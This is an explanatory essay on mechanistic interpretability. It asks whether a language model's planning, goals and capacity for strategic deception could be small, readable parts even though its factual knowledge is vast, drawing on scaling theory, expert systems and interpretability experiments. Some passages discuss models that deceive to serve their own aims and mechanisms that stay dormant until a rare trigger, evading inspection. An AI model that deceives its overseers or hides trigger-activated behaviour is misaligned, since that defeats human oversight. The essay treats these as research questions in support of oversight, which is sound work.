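# Whether planning and goal pursuit could be compact even when knowledge is long-tailed

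## What is being claimed, and what would "compact" mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person could identify the parts and explain what each one does. Much of the interest in it comes from safety, because a developer who could read a model's plans and aims from its internals would not have to rely only on how the model behaves in tests. This is hard because a large language model (a network trained to continue text and then, usually, to follow instructions and complete tasks) holds so many facts, associations and rules of thumb that no team could go through them all. Some researchers hope that the machinery for planning, whatever determines the model's goal, and the capacity to deceive may be few and small, so that people could understand those parts without examining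 the rest.

### Reading a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from those weights for each input. At each layer, or stage of the chain, the activations form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Language model training usually has two phases. Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts them further to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

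*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, divides reverse engineering into three steps: cut the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and check the hypothesis. Single neurons make poor components because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activation that stand for some property of the input or of the model's own processing, and they usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space. A *mechanism* is any part of the computation that does an identifiable job. A *circuit* is a mechanism described in terms of connected components. According to the definitions in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), the analyst wants the smallest set of components that accounts for the behaviour.

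Features are hard to count because a layer can hold more of them than it has dimensions. For example, a layer with two dimensions can hold three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart. When one feature is on at strength 1, the readout is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, which the network can clip to zero. If two features come on together, however, each reads only 0.5, and the scheme begins to fail. This overlapping storage is called *superposition*, and it is well suited to rare facts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that it helps only when features are rarely on, since otherwise the interference cancels the gain.

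The most popular tool for separating overlapping features is the *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that approximates an activation vector x by x̂, a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The network computes a weight fᵢ for each direction. In a common version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary. The results are mixed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-entry dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 review, lists six negative findings about these dictionaries, including on the question of whether the directions are the model's own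 features or mixtures of them.

Other tools take less work and do not attempt a full list. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. *Steering* means changing what the model does by changing its activations while it runs, typically by adding a direction to them. A direction or small set of weights that can be used to change a behaviour is a *handle* on that behaviour, however large the mechanism that produces it.

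### The route planner

A satellite navigation program illustrates how planning could be compact when knowledge is not. Suppose its map has 50 million junctions and 120 million road segments. The program finds the shortest route with Dijkstra's algorithm. For every junction v, it stores the length d(v) of the best route found so far from the start to v. Initially, d(v) is zero at the start and infinite everywhere else. The program picks the unvisited junction u with the smallest d(u) and marks it as visited. Then, for each road of length w from u to a neighbour v, it replaces d(v) with d(u) + w if that is smaller. It repeats these steps until it picks the destination. The algorithm fits into a few lines of code, say 500 bytes.

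The map is much bigger. A junction number takes 26 bits (2²⁶ is about 67 million), so a segment with two ends and a 16-bit length takes 68 bits, and 120 million segments take about a gigabyte, not counting street names, speed limits and banned turns. No formula will generate all this, because the routes of roads depend on rivers, hills and old property lines. The destination takes only 26 bits because it is a single junction number that points into the map.

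A person can learn how this program plans by reading the 500 bytes, and change its destination by overwriting the 26 bits, without studying the map in either case. When the system is a trained model, this kind of overwriting is called *retargeting*.

The pointer can't be interpreted without the map, though. An inspector who finds the number 31,407,226 in the program's memory has found the goal but doesn't know what it is. The inspector must look it up to learn that the junction is outside a hospital, or outside an ammunition depot, and may have to look up much of what surrounds it to judge whether the trip is a bad idea. That is still far less than reading the whole map. But a neural network lacks the navigation program's index, so we can't infer from this example how much of a network's knowledge an inspector would need.

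The example also favours the claim of compactness because a programmer wrote the planner and the map as separate files. A driver with thirty years' experience of a town may turn left at the church without comparing routes. An *amortised policy* is a learned mapping from situation to action that gives the results of planning without doing any planning at the time. A network that worked this way might contain no separate 500-byte planner.

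### The argument in steps

Carried over to a large neural network, the argument has four premises.

1. A model's world knowledge is a long tail, in which a very large number of rarely needed items together account for much of the total. It is too large for anyone to reverse-engineer.
2. Search, goal representations and strategic deception are not part of that tail. They are compact.
3. People can find these parts in a trained network without first working through the tail.
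4. Understanding these parts is enough for the purposes of safety.

*Search* here means generating possible actions or plans, evaluating them against a criterion and choosing among them. A *goal representation* is whatever inside the model specifies the outcome its choices are directed towards. *Strategic deception* means causing someone to believe something false because that serves the deceiver's aim.

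The premise that knowledge is long-tailed motivates the argument, but the conclusion depends little on it logically. If world knowledge could be described briefly, full reverse engineering would be realistic and nobody would need a shortcut. The conclusion fails if any of the other premises is false.

Eric Michaud's January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, gives the clearest recent statement of the hope. It revisits a theory of why models improve so regularly as they grow, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). In this theory, a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, or quanta, and the network learns them in order of how often they are useful. If those frequencies follow a power law, the theory predicts that the model's error will too.

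Taken alone, that theory suggests that each increase in scale adds rarer items than the one before. Michaud now suspects that larger models gain both very sparse mechanisms, used on very few inputs, and denser ones, used on many. He hopes that the dense mechanisms are the ones relevant to safety. He also guesses that pretraining adds more of the sparse mechanisms and reinforcement learning more of the dense ones.

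All of this is a hope and a guess rather than a finding, though there is some reason to believe the guess. Predicting text rewards a model for knowing one more surname or river, whereas a reward for finishing long tasks favours habits that help with nearly all of them, such as checking intermediate results. But this reasoning only covers what would be useful to a model. It leaves open what training actually produces and whether the dangerous mechanisms are among the frequently used ones.

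To claim that understanding the compact parts is *enough*, one must also show that nothing dangerous has been missed. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) ties safety to the ability to make statements about all of a network's features, because only then could anyone say that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. Someone who has found a planner and read its goal has not ruled out a second planner, or a habit in the long tail that does damage without any planning. Ruling these out seems to require the full survey of features that studying only the compact parts was supposed to avoid.

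A defender of the argument could reply that a second planner in regular use would be detectable on many inputs, so a search for dense mechanisms should find it. This works for mechanisms that run all the time, but not for one that stays inactive until a rare trigger appears, because such a mechanism is sparse by definition.

### The precedent of expert systems

The idea that reasoning is small and knowledge large goes back to the early decades of AI. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, from the late 1950s, used one method for many puzzles. It compared the current state with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. The description of each puzzle was a separate input. Later programs relied more on knowledge. The first to do so was DENDRAL, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, part of a Stanford group's account of its own work.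 Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL in the mid-1960s to infer the structure of organic molecules.

The same group then built MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, and divided it into a knowledge base of several hundred if–then rules and an inference engine. The engine worked backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for a rule that led to it and then trying to establish that rule's conditions. When it ran out of rules, it asked the doctor. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the group's account, records some surprise that such a simple method was adequate for expert-level reasoning.

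In late 1974 Bill van Melle began to test whether MYCIN's inference engine could work without its medical knowledge. He replaced the medical rules with fifteen rules for diagnosing a car's horn circuit, taken from a 1975 Pontiac service manual. The engine worked with the new rules, and the group then developed it, without the medical rules, as EMYCIN, for "Essential MYCIN". This is about as close as anyone has come to building the route planner's division of labour into a program that reasons like a professional.

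EMYCIN's inference procedure was small, but the program around it was not. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* gives the size of EMYCIN as about 45,000 words of resident memory plus 80,000 of swapped code, which left some 80,000 words for the rules and the working data of a consultation. Much of that code presumably served the user interface and the tools for entering rules. The engine was also not entirely free of medical content, since its code in places used the word "organism" to mean "cause".

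More seriously, much of the strategy had leaked into the rules. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger describe finding this when they tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach students how to diagnose. The order of the conditions in a rule made the program determine whether there was an infection before trying to identify it, and a condition about the patient's age was there to stop it from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. MYCIN also followed the principle that circumstantial evidence still counts, with less weight, when laboratory evidence is available. This principle was not written down anywhere in the program but was "compiled identically into 40 pairs of rules". And MYCIN had no way to generate meningitis as a possible diagnosis, because it relied on the doctor to bring it a suitable case.

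Clancey and Letsinger then showed that the separation was possible by writing the strategy as its own set of rules, which mention no particular disease. But MYCIN had performed well without it. Its builders had intended to keep reasoning apart from knowledge, and they still mixed the two to this extent. Training is not designed to keep them apart, so there is less reason to expect a clean division unless something in the process favours one.

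Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a similar distinction from the history of the field. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to build in only the general methods that can capture that complexity, above all search and learning. In chess, and twenty years later in Go, programs that searched on a massive scale beat those that relied on human understanding. This is good evidence that a short search procedure can accomplish a lot. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside a trained network, because people wrote the search procedure in both games. Sutton does not claim that a network trained on text would form its own search procedure.

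Sutton's list of hopelessly complex contents includes "multiple agents" alongside space and objects. This is awkward for the claim that deception is compact, because a deceiver needs some model of what another person believes and would believe if told this or that. By Sutton's division, a good part of deception would then be complex.

### Four senses of "compact"

The route planner is compact in four ways: its code is short, the code sits in one file, 26 bits control where it goes, and it runs on every trip. That makes it a persuasive example, but also makes it easy to miss that a mechanism can have any one of these properties without the others.

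A mechanism is *short to describe* if a brief program would reproduce what it does. The usual measure is K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. This length can depend heavily on y. Describing the destination takes 26 bits given the map, but without the map, the description would have to include part of it. A rule can be short to describe without being stored in one place or used often. For example, one sentence can state that a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it. Yet the rule may appear in thousands of places in a bank's old software, because each programmer rewrote the date handling. No single edit would change it everywhere, and it affects hardly any of the dates that customers enter. Similarly, MYCIN's principle about circumstantial evidence could be stated in a single sentence, but changing it meant changing eighty rules.

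A mechanism is *confined to few parts* if only a few components carry it out. For example, a codebook that assigns a random string to each of a million words can occupy a single file. Because the strings are random, nothing much shorter than the file describes it. An editor could delete the whole file, but no small change would turn it into a different working code, and it may go unused for years. An analyst who found something like this in a network would know where to look but would still have a million entries to read.

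A mechanism is *controllable through a small handle* if a small change reliably changes the behaviour. For example, pulling one fire alarm lever can empty an office tower. The evacuation has no short description, because two thousand people each take a particular coat, staircase and detour, and the lever reveals very little about how they find their way out. Steering experiments have the same limitation. When adding a direction to a model's activations changes its behaviour, the experimenter has shown that a handle exists, but the machinery that responds to it could be any size.

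Finally, a mechanism may be compact only in the sense that the network *uses it on a large share of inputs*. English spelling is used whenever anyone writes English, yet it takes a dictionary to describe, it is spread over the habits of millions of writers, and generations of reformers have failed to find a simple way to change it. Frequency also depends on how finely one divides the system. English spelling as a whole is in constant use, but most individual words rarely come up. Similarly, a planner that drew on thousands of special-purpose rules of thumb would seem to be used on many inputs or few, depending on whether the analyst counted it as one mechanism or counted each rule separately.

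Michaud's hope is about frequent use. For people to understand the dangerous parts of a network, those parts would also need to be short to describe. Finding them would be easier if they sat in few components, or at least if there were some other way to pick them out. Frequent use does help a little with finding them, because a network gains least from superposition when features are often active, and so has less reason to pack those features tightly among others.

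On the other hand, sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool, may be poorly suited to them. Training penalizes dictionary entries according to how often and how strongly they are active, which discourages entries that would be active on most inputs. The dictionary's contents also depend on the text used to train it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a finding that autoencoders trained on pretraining data generally had no good entry for the refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on data in chat format did.

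## Is a model's world knowledge really a long tail that cannot be shortened?

The theory of quanta, in which a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge and skill in order of usefulness, gives the long tail a definite shape. Rank the pieces by how often they help to predict the next word, and suppose that the k-th piece helps on a share of words proportional to k^−(a+1), for some positive number a. Suppose also that every piece reduces the error by the same amount on the words where it helps. Once a model has learned the first n pieces, the error that it could still remove is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

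(n+1)^−(a+1) + (n+2)^−(a+1) + … ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(a+1) dk = n^−a / a

The remaining error therefore falls as n^−a, so halving it means multiplying n by 2^(1/a). DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study estimated an exponent of 0.34 for growth in model size. With a = 0.34, the factor is about 7.7, so a model with a million pieces would need 7.7 million to halve its remaining error and 59 million to halve it again.

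The tail's share of all uses depends heavily on the exponent a. At 0.34, the Chinchilla value, the thousand most useful pieces account for about 92 per cent of all uses, so the tail is fairly thin. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. At that value, the top thousand pieces account for less than half of all uses, and everything after the first million accounts for about 30 per cent. Much of the gap between the two exponents probably comes from the fitting method, since the Chinchilla fit first subtracts an estimate of the error that no model could remove.

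The theory is a conjecture, though Michaud and colleagues showed that it can work on a task built to match its assumptions. They trained a small network on 500 puzzles, each of which asked whether three particular bits in a string added up to an odd number. The frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law. The network learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency and each one fairly suddenly, while its average error fell smoothly. In the Pythia models, which were trained on real language, the error on most individual words instead improved at several model sizes rather than dropping at one. The theory can explain this if most words draw on many pieces of knowledge at once, but then it fits gradual improvement as easily as sudden improvement. In his 2026 essay, Michaud counts the many smooth curves as a reason for doubt and concedes that he has no clean test that could falsify the theory.

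### How much a network can store

Direct measurements of storage don't depend on that theory. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented facts. Their main dataset contains biographies of up to 20 million fictitious people. They drew each person's details at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 degree subjects and 263 employers, so each biography holds about 47 bits of information. The biography also gives a city of work, which adds no information because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters.

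Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter (weight) after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. That is enough for about 1.5 billion facts like the year a museum opened, at about 9 bits each.

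In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a string contains 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives the string probability p, a compression program using that model can write it in −log₂ p bits, so the model has memorised the difference between that and 704 bits. The total memorised across the dataset levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter, however many more strings the researchers added.

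The number of bits stored per parameter varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 in a similar test with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2, possibly an underestimate, for a small set of extra weights added to an existing language model. But when researchers varied the size of the whole model, its capacity grew roughly in proportion.

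Random strings cannot be compressed, so these experiments show how much a network can hold but not whether it could store ordinary knowledge more compactly. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text. The models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full. Given more text, they memorised less of it and began to predict unseen text better. One explanation is that a full network has to save space by sharing information between passages. Some of what a model learns from text can evidently be compressed, and a shortage of space seems to encourage this.

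### Rare facts in real models

Researchers can guarantee how many times a model sees an invented fact, but not a real one. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted, for a large set of quiz questions, how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. Accuracy rose with that count in models of up to 176 billion parameters. The paper estimates that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the training data, unless they could look the answers up. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent.

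Improvements in training do not seem to have reduced the number of parameters a model needs to store facts. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, down to the founding years of little-known institutions and the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). Among models of the same size, scores rose with release date by an estimated 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the number of parameters needed to store facts had fallen as fast as models have improved on standard benchmarks, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month.

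The choice of questions may partly explain the link with model size. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which tends to favour large models. The filter seems less likely to hide an improvement over time among models of equal size, so that result deserves more weight.

Li also found that in mixture-of-experts models, which run only a fraction of their weights on each token, the total number of weights predicted factual recall better than the number active per token. This fits the idea that many facts are stored in parts of the network that most inputs don't use.

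### An attempt to read a lookup

We can know how many bits a network stores without knowing how it retrieves them. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain retrieval in one narrow case. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

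Pythia is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. Its attention layers move information between words, and its MLP layers process each word's information separately. The team disabled parts of the model to narrow the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. Given a first name and a surname, these layers alone produced the right sport 86 per cent of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

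To do this, the layers have to respond to the combination of first name and surname, rather than add up evidence from each. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan does. For a single athlete, one neuron could detect the combination by computing max(0, m + j − 1), where m is 1 if the first name is Michael, j is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and both are otherwise 0.

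Two results contradicted the team's simplest hypothesis, which was that many neurons do something like this in parallel, each for its own overlapping set of athletes, so that their errors cancel out. If that were true, the five layers would barely need one another, but performance dropped significantly when the team cut the connections between them. The neurons that matter for Jordan's sport would also matter just as much for everything else the model knows about him. When the team measured how much each neuron mattered for nine facts about Jordan, however, they found almost no correlation from one fact to another, except a moderate one between the year the NBA drafted him and a year he played in the Olympics.

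They then considered a two-stage process in which the early layers scramble each name into a unique code and the later layers look up that code. Pure scrambling should leave no trace of the sport in the early layers. But a probe could guess the sport from the raw names about half the time, against a third by chance, and its accuracy climbed fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do. They did break up the additive structure of the names, however, so they may do some scrambling. The team could neither establish this nor rule it out.

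They did find one neuron that was much more active for baseball players. When they fixed it at its average value, the model's error on those players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. But on other text, the same neuron responded to the word "External" in "External links".

In a later post, the Google DeepMind team argued that there may be nothing more to find. When a network solves a problem by a general method, its intermediate steps should correspond to general properties of the input, such as the edges in a picture. If the answers are arbitrary, no general property helps to predict them. A neuron halfway through the lookup might have an activation of 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge and other values for other people. An analyst can list all those values, but the list is another lookup table, and no shorter description explains them.

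This argument strictly applies only to pure memorisation, and the probe's success on raw names shows that sports are not quite a pure case. The experiment was also a single attempt on a small model, with far fewer athletes than neurons, which makes it hard to distinguish between competing explanations of what a neuron does. Still, the team tested specific hypotheses on a task chosen for its simplicity and did not find a mechanism. The lookup they isolated is confined to a few layers, but it doesn't appear to have a short description.

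### The price of listing rare features

The tail also shows up when researchers list a network's features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. They looked for entries that stood for particular chemical elements and found that larger dictionaries covered rarer elements, roughly in order of how often the elements appear in text. The model could name every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60 per cent of them.

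"Scaling Monosemanticity" suggests that a concept which appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries. Under the power law above, with a = 0.34, reaching ten times further down the list would then take a dictionary about 22 times as large. Claude 3 Sonnet is an old model by now, and better methods may have reduced the size needed. But an entry that is almost never used does little to lower an autoencoder's training loss, so rare features are still likely to require the largest dictionaries.

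### Large, incompressible, disorganised

The evidence that a model knows an enormous amount is stronger than the evidence that its knowledge is too tangled to simplify, though people often infer the second from the first.

There is good evidence that a model's knowledge is *large*. Capacity grows with the number of parameters, and larger models recall more rare facts.

Knowledge of arbitrary facts is incompressible. General knowledge can narrow the year a university opened to a range of about 500 years, but the remaining 9 bits have to be memorised. Knowledge of regular domains can be compressed. A few lines of arithmetic, for example, can replace a table of sums for all 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. Much of what people call knowledge is only partly regular. Most English nouns form their plural with an "s", for instance, but a speaker has to memorise "children". The storage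 experiments used random data and Li excluded questions that a rule could answer, so neither can show what share of a real model's knowledge is arbitrary.

Neither of the other claims implies that the knowledge is *disorganised*. The numbers in a telephone directory are close to random, yet anyone who knows the alphabet can find the one they want. The biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li invented are nearly incompressible, but they would fit into a spreadsheet with a row for each person. Nobody could explain how the five layers in the athlete lookup worked, but Google DeepMind's team could read the sport from their output using the same few directions for every athlete. So a network may store facts in a way that no one can follow and still output them in a consistent format for its later layers to use. Some researchers expect that even a very large world model could be easy to navigate for this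 sort of reason.

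## Does reasoning ability come apart from stored facts?

A planner that works in many situations cannot depend on the particular facts of any one of them. Dijkstra's algorithm works as well on a new town as on a familiar one because it applies the same steps to every map. If a language model's general skills and stored facts were so mixed together that neither could work without the other, a separable planner would be unlikely, since planning is itself a general skill. If the skills and facts are separable, that supports the argument for compactness but does not settle it, because planning might not be among the skills that separate, and whatever remains without the facts might still be enormous.

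Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks reasoning ability can be largely separated from stored facts. In 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core", a model of perhaps a billion parameters that gives up most encyclopedic knowledge in exchange for ability. It would reason through problems well and look up the facts it lacked. He also suspects that today's models rely too heavily on what they have memorised, and that losing some of it might improve them.

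Researchers have tested parts of this idea by removing facts from trained models, building models that keep facts in a separate store, and checking what training different abilities require. "Reasoning" in this work covers logic puzzles, mathematics, code and the use of information supplied in the prompt, and the results are not the same for all of these abilities.

### Cutting facts out of a trained model

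The crudest method is pruning, which means deleting weights. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters, removing the weights in each layer that least affected that layer's output. It measured what share of the weights could be deleted before accuracy fell by a twentieth. The limit was 30 to 40 per cent for quiz questions that the models had to answer from memory, and 50 to 60 per cent when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. It was 70 per cent when the passage contradicted the real fact and the models had to follow the passage, so memory could not help. Separately trained smaller models showed the same pattern.

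So recalling facts takes more weights than using information in the prompt. But a 33-billion-parameter model still has 13 billion parameters after losing 60 per cent of them, and copying an answer out of a passage requires only simple reasoning.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, made a more selective cut using the curvature of the model's error, which measures how sharply the error rises when someone nudges the weights in a particular direction. A small nudge in the wrong direction tends to ruin a memorised passage, but that direction is different for each passage. Suppose one direction matters equally for all text, with a curvature of 1, and another matters for only one passage in 10,000, with a curvature of 200. Averaged over all the text, the first still has a curvature of 1, while the second has only 0.02.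 Memorised material should therefore lie mostly in directions with low average curvature.

The edit has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. At a weight matrix W in an MLP layer, record the incoming activations a and the gradients g at the output, which measure how much the error would change if the output changed.
2. Compute the averages A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. The eigenvectors vⱼ of A are the main patterns in the incoming activations, and each eigenvalue μⱼ gives the strength of a pattern. The eigenvectors uᵢ of G are patterns in the output, and each eigenvalue λᵢ gives the sensitivity of the error to one of them.
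3. Rewrite W as a sum of pieces Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Each piece picks up one incoming pattern and produces one outgoing pattern. The average curvature that goes with it is roughly λᵢμⱼ.
4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for 60 per cent of the total, and delete the rest.

Merullo and colleagues did this to two of the three weight matrices in each of three late MLP layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Beforehand, the model could complete 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it completed 3.4 per cent. For historical quotations, which the team had not used to tune the edit, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

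| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model was nearly as good as the original at logic and at using supplied text, and its accuracy on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent. Its arithmetic declined more than its factual recall. In one word problem about flocks of sheep, it wrote out the same working as the original, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

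Accuracy also fell sharply on a few of the logic-style tasks. It dropped from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent on counting objects, and from 70.8 to 62.4 per cent on deciding whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point. Both tasks involve small sums, so damaged arithmetic may explain much of the drop.

The edit also affected some facts more than others. The edited model still named countries' largest cities about as accurately as before, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent. In general, accuracy changed least for the relations that probably appear most often in training text. The model could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution, but it made mistakes in the witches' chant from *Macbeth*.

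The edit therefore seems to preserve what the model uses often and damage what it uses rarely, whether that is reasoning or facts. Common facts survive along with logic, while arithmetic is damaged along with rare facts. Suppressing recitation does not by itself cause this damage. A rival method used examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off. It cut recitation of similar passages to 6 per cent, and the model kept 98 per cent of its score on one set of quiz questions and 90 per cent on school mathematics. However, the model could still recite 60 per cent of the historical quotations.

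Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate by a precise method that uses its own directions. Low average curvature could indicate either a lookup table or a delicate mechanism that few inputs need, and a specialised planner could be such a mechanism.

### Building the store separately

If engineers provide a separate place for facts, training might put them there. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple tried this in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2026), using a small "anchor" model and a large bank of additional weights. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by similarity, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and so on. At several levels, each group had its own block of weights. For each document or question, the system found the matching group at each of these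 levels and attached its block to the anchor. Text about chemistry therefore trained the chemistry blocks but not the football blocks, while all text trained the anchor.

With an anchor of 1.4 billion parameters, the matching blocks had 153 million parameters, drawn from a bank of 21 billion. The control was a single general-purpose block of the same size, attached to every question. On benchmarks that need specific knowledge, the matching blocks scored 54.9 per cent and the general-purpose block 51.3. On benchmarks that need only common knowledge, the two were almost equal, at 64.5 and 64.4. An ordinary model of the anchor's size gave the correct atomic number for 17 per cent of the elements mentioned least often in the training data, and the matching blocks raised this to 83 per cent. In a smaller version of the system, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut accuracy on atomic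 numbers from 70 to 20 per cent.

This is good evidence that training can place rare facts in a known location, but weaker evidence about what remains in the anchor. With the general-purpose block, the anchor scored slightly higher on specific knowledge than it had before any memory was added (51.3 per cent against 49.7), so it evidently still held its own facts. The main benchmarks also include no mathematics or code, and Pouransari and colleagues leave improving the anchor's reasoning to future work.

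DeepSeek's Engram, by contrast, has been tested on many reasoning tasks. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary transformers can't look anything up without a lot of computation. An earlier study found that one model needed about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". The first layers represented only the country, later ones a royal title, and the sixth the person. Engram gives the model a large table indexed by the last two or three tokens. At two points in the network, the model fetches the table's entry v for those tokens, computes a number α between 0 and 1 from how well the entry fits the current activations, and adds roughly αv to them. An entry that doesn't fit the context therefore has little effect.

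The comparison was unusually fair because both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The only difference was that the Engram model had 55 experts (blocks of weights that the network chooses among for each token) instead of 72, and used the freed parameters for a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The Engram model scored 60.4 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 57.4 for the other model. Its lead was larger on a collection of hard reasoning tasks, where it scored 55.9 against 50.9. It also scored higher on competition mathematics, with 30.7 against 28.3. But on PopQA, which asks for facts about particular people and things, it scored only 19.4 against 19.2.

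Oddly, the memory table improved reasoning more than it improved the recall of obscure facts. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the early layers no longer have to assemble familiar phrases, so the network can begin harder processing at an earlier layer. In support, they found that activations at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the ordinary model.

This partly supports separation, because a network can evidently use a separate lookup when it has one, and reason better as a result. But the experiment also suggests that an ordinary transformer uses the same layers for lookup and reasoning, which weakens the case for separation in the models safety researchers mostly have to deal with. The rest of the Engram model isn't purely for reasoning either, since its 21 billion parameters can also store facts. In smaller models, performance was best when the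 table got only 20 to 25 per cent of the spare capacity and fell when it got more, so lookup could not replace computation.

HRM-Text (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in size to Karpathy's proposal. It has a billion parameters in two modules, which it runs repeatedly before it produces each token. In each cycle, the fast module runs three times, then the slow one runs once. Training it from scratch cost about $1,500 and used 40 billion unique tokens, all of them instructions paired with responses. It scored 84.5 per cent on school mathematics problems and 56.2 per cent on competition problems. Llama 3.2 3B, which has three times as many parameters and trained on 9 trillion tokens, scored 77.7 and 48.0 per cent.

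Wang and colleagues suggest that a compact model can learn to reason without the broad memorisation that usually comes with pretraining. The scores offer some support, since HRM-Text is well ahead of Olmo 3 7B, a much larger open model, on mathematics but about five points behind it on MMLU. But HRM-Text's MMLU score of 60.7 per cent still indicates a fair amount of knowledge, and the published comparison includes no test of obscure facts. A billion parameters could also store about 2 billion bits of facts at measured storage rates.

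The training data is a further difficulty because it includes several large collections of worked mathematics problems. A far larger model wrote the solutions in one of them, OpenMathInstruct-2, and many of its problems were derived from the training sets of the same two mathematics benchmarks. An ordinary transformer of the same size, given similar training data and the same amount of computation, still reached 75.1 and 48.4 per cent on them, so much of the result comes from the data and the training method rather than from the two modules. Wang and colleagues checked for copied test questions and found little sign that they had inflated the scores, but their check only detects matching runs of words and would miss a familiar problem with new numbers. HRM-Text shows that a small model can become good at these problems with little training, but not how much general reasoning it has learned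 or whether a model without broad knowledge could have produced the worked solutions.

### What each ability needs from training

If facts have to be stored one by one and skills do not, they should make different demands on a model as it grows. Training takes roughly 6pt operations, where p is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. A budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or 200 million parameters on 5 billion. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, varied this trade-off at nine budgets, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Larger models trained on less data did best on knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more data did best on code.

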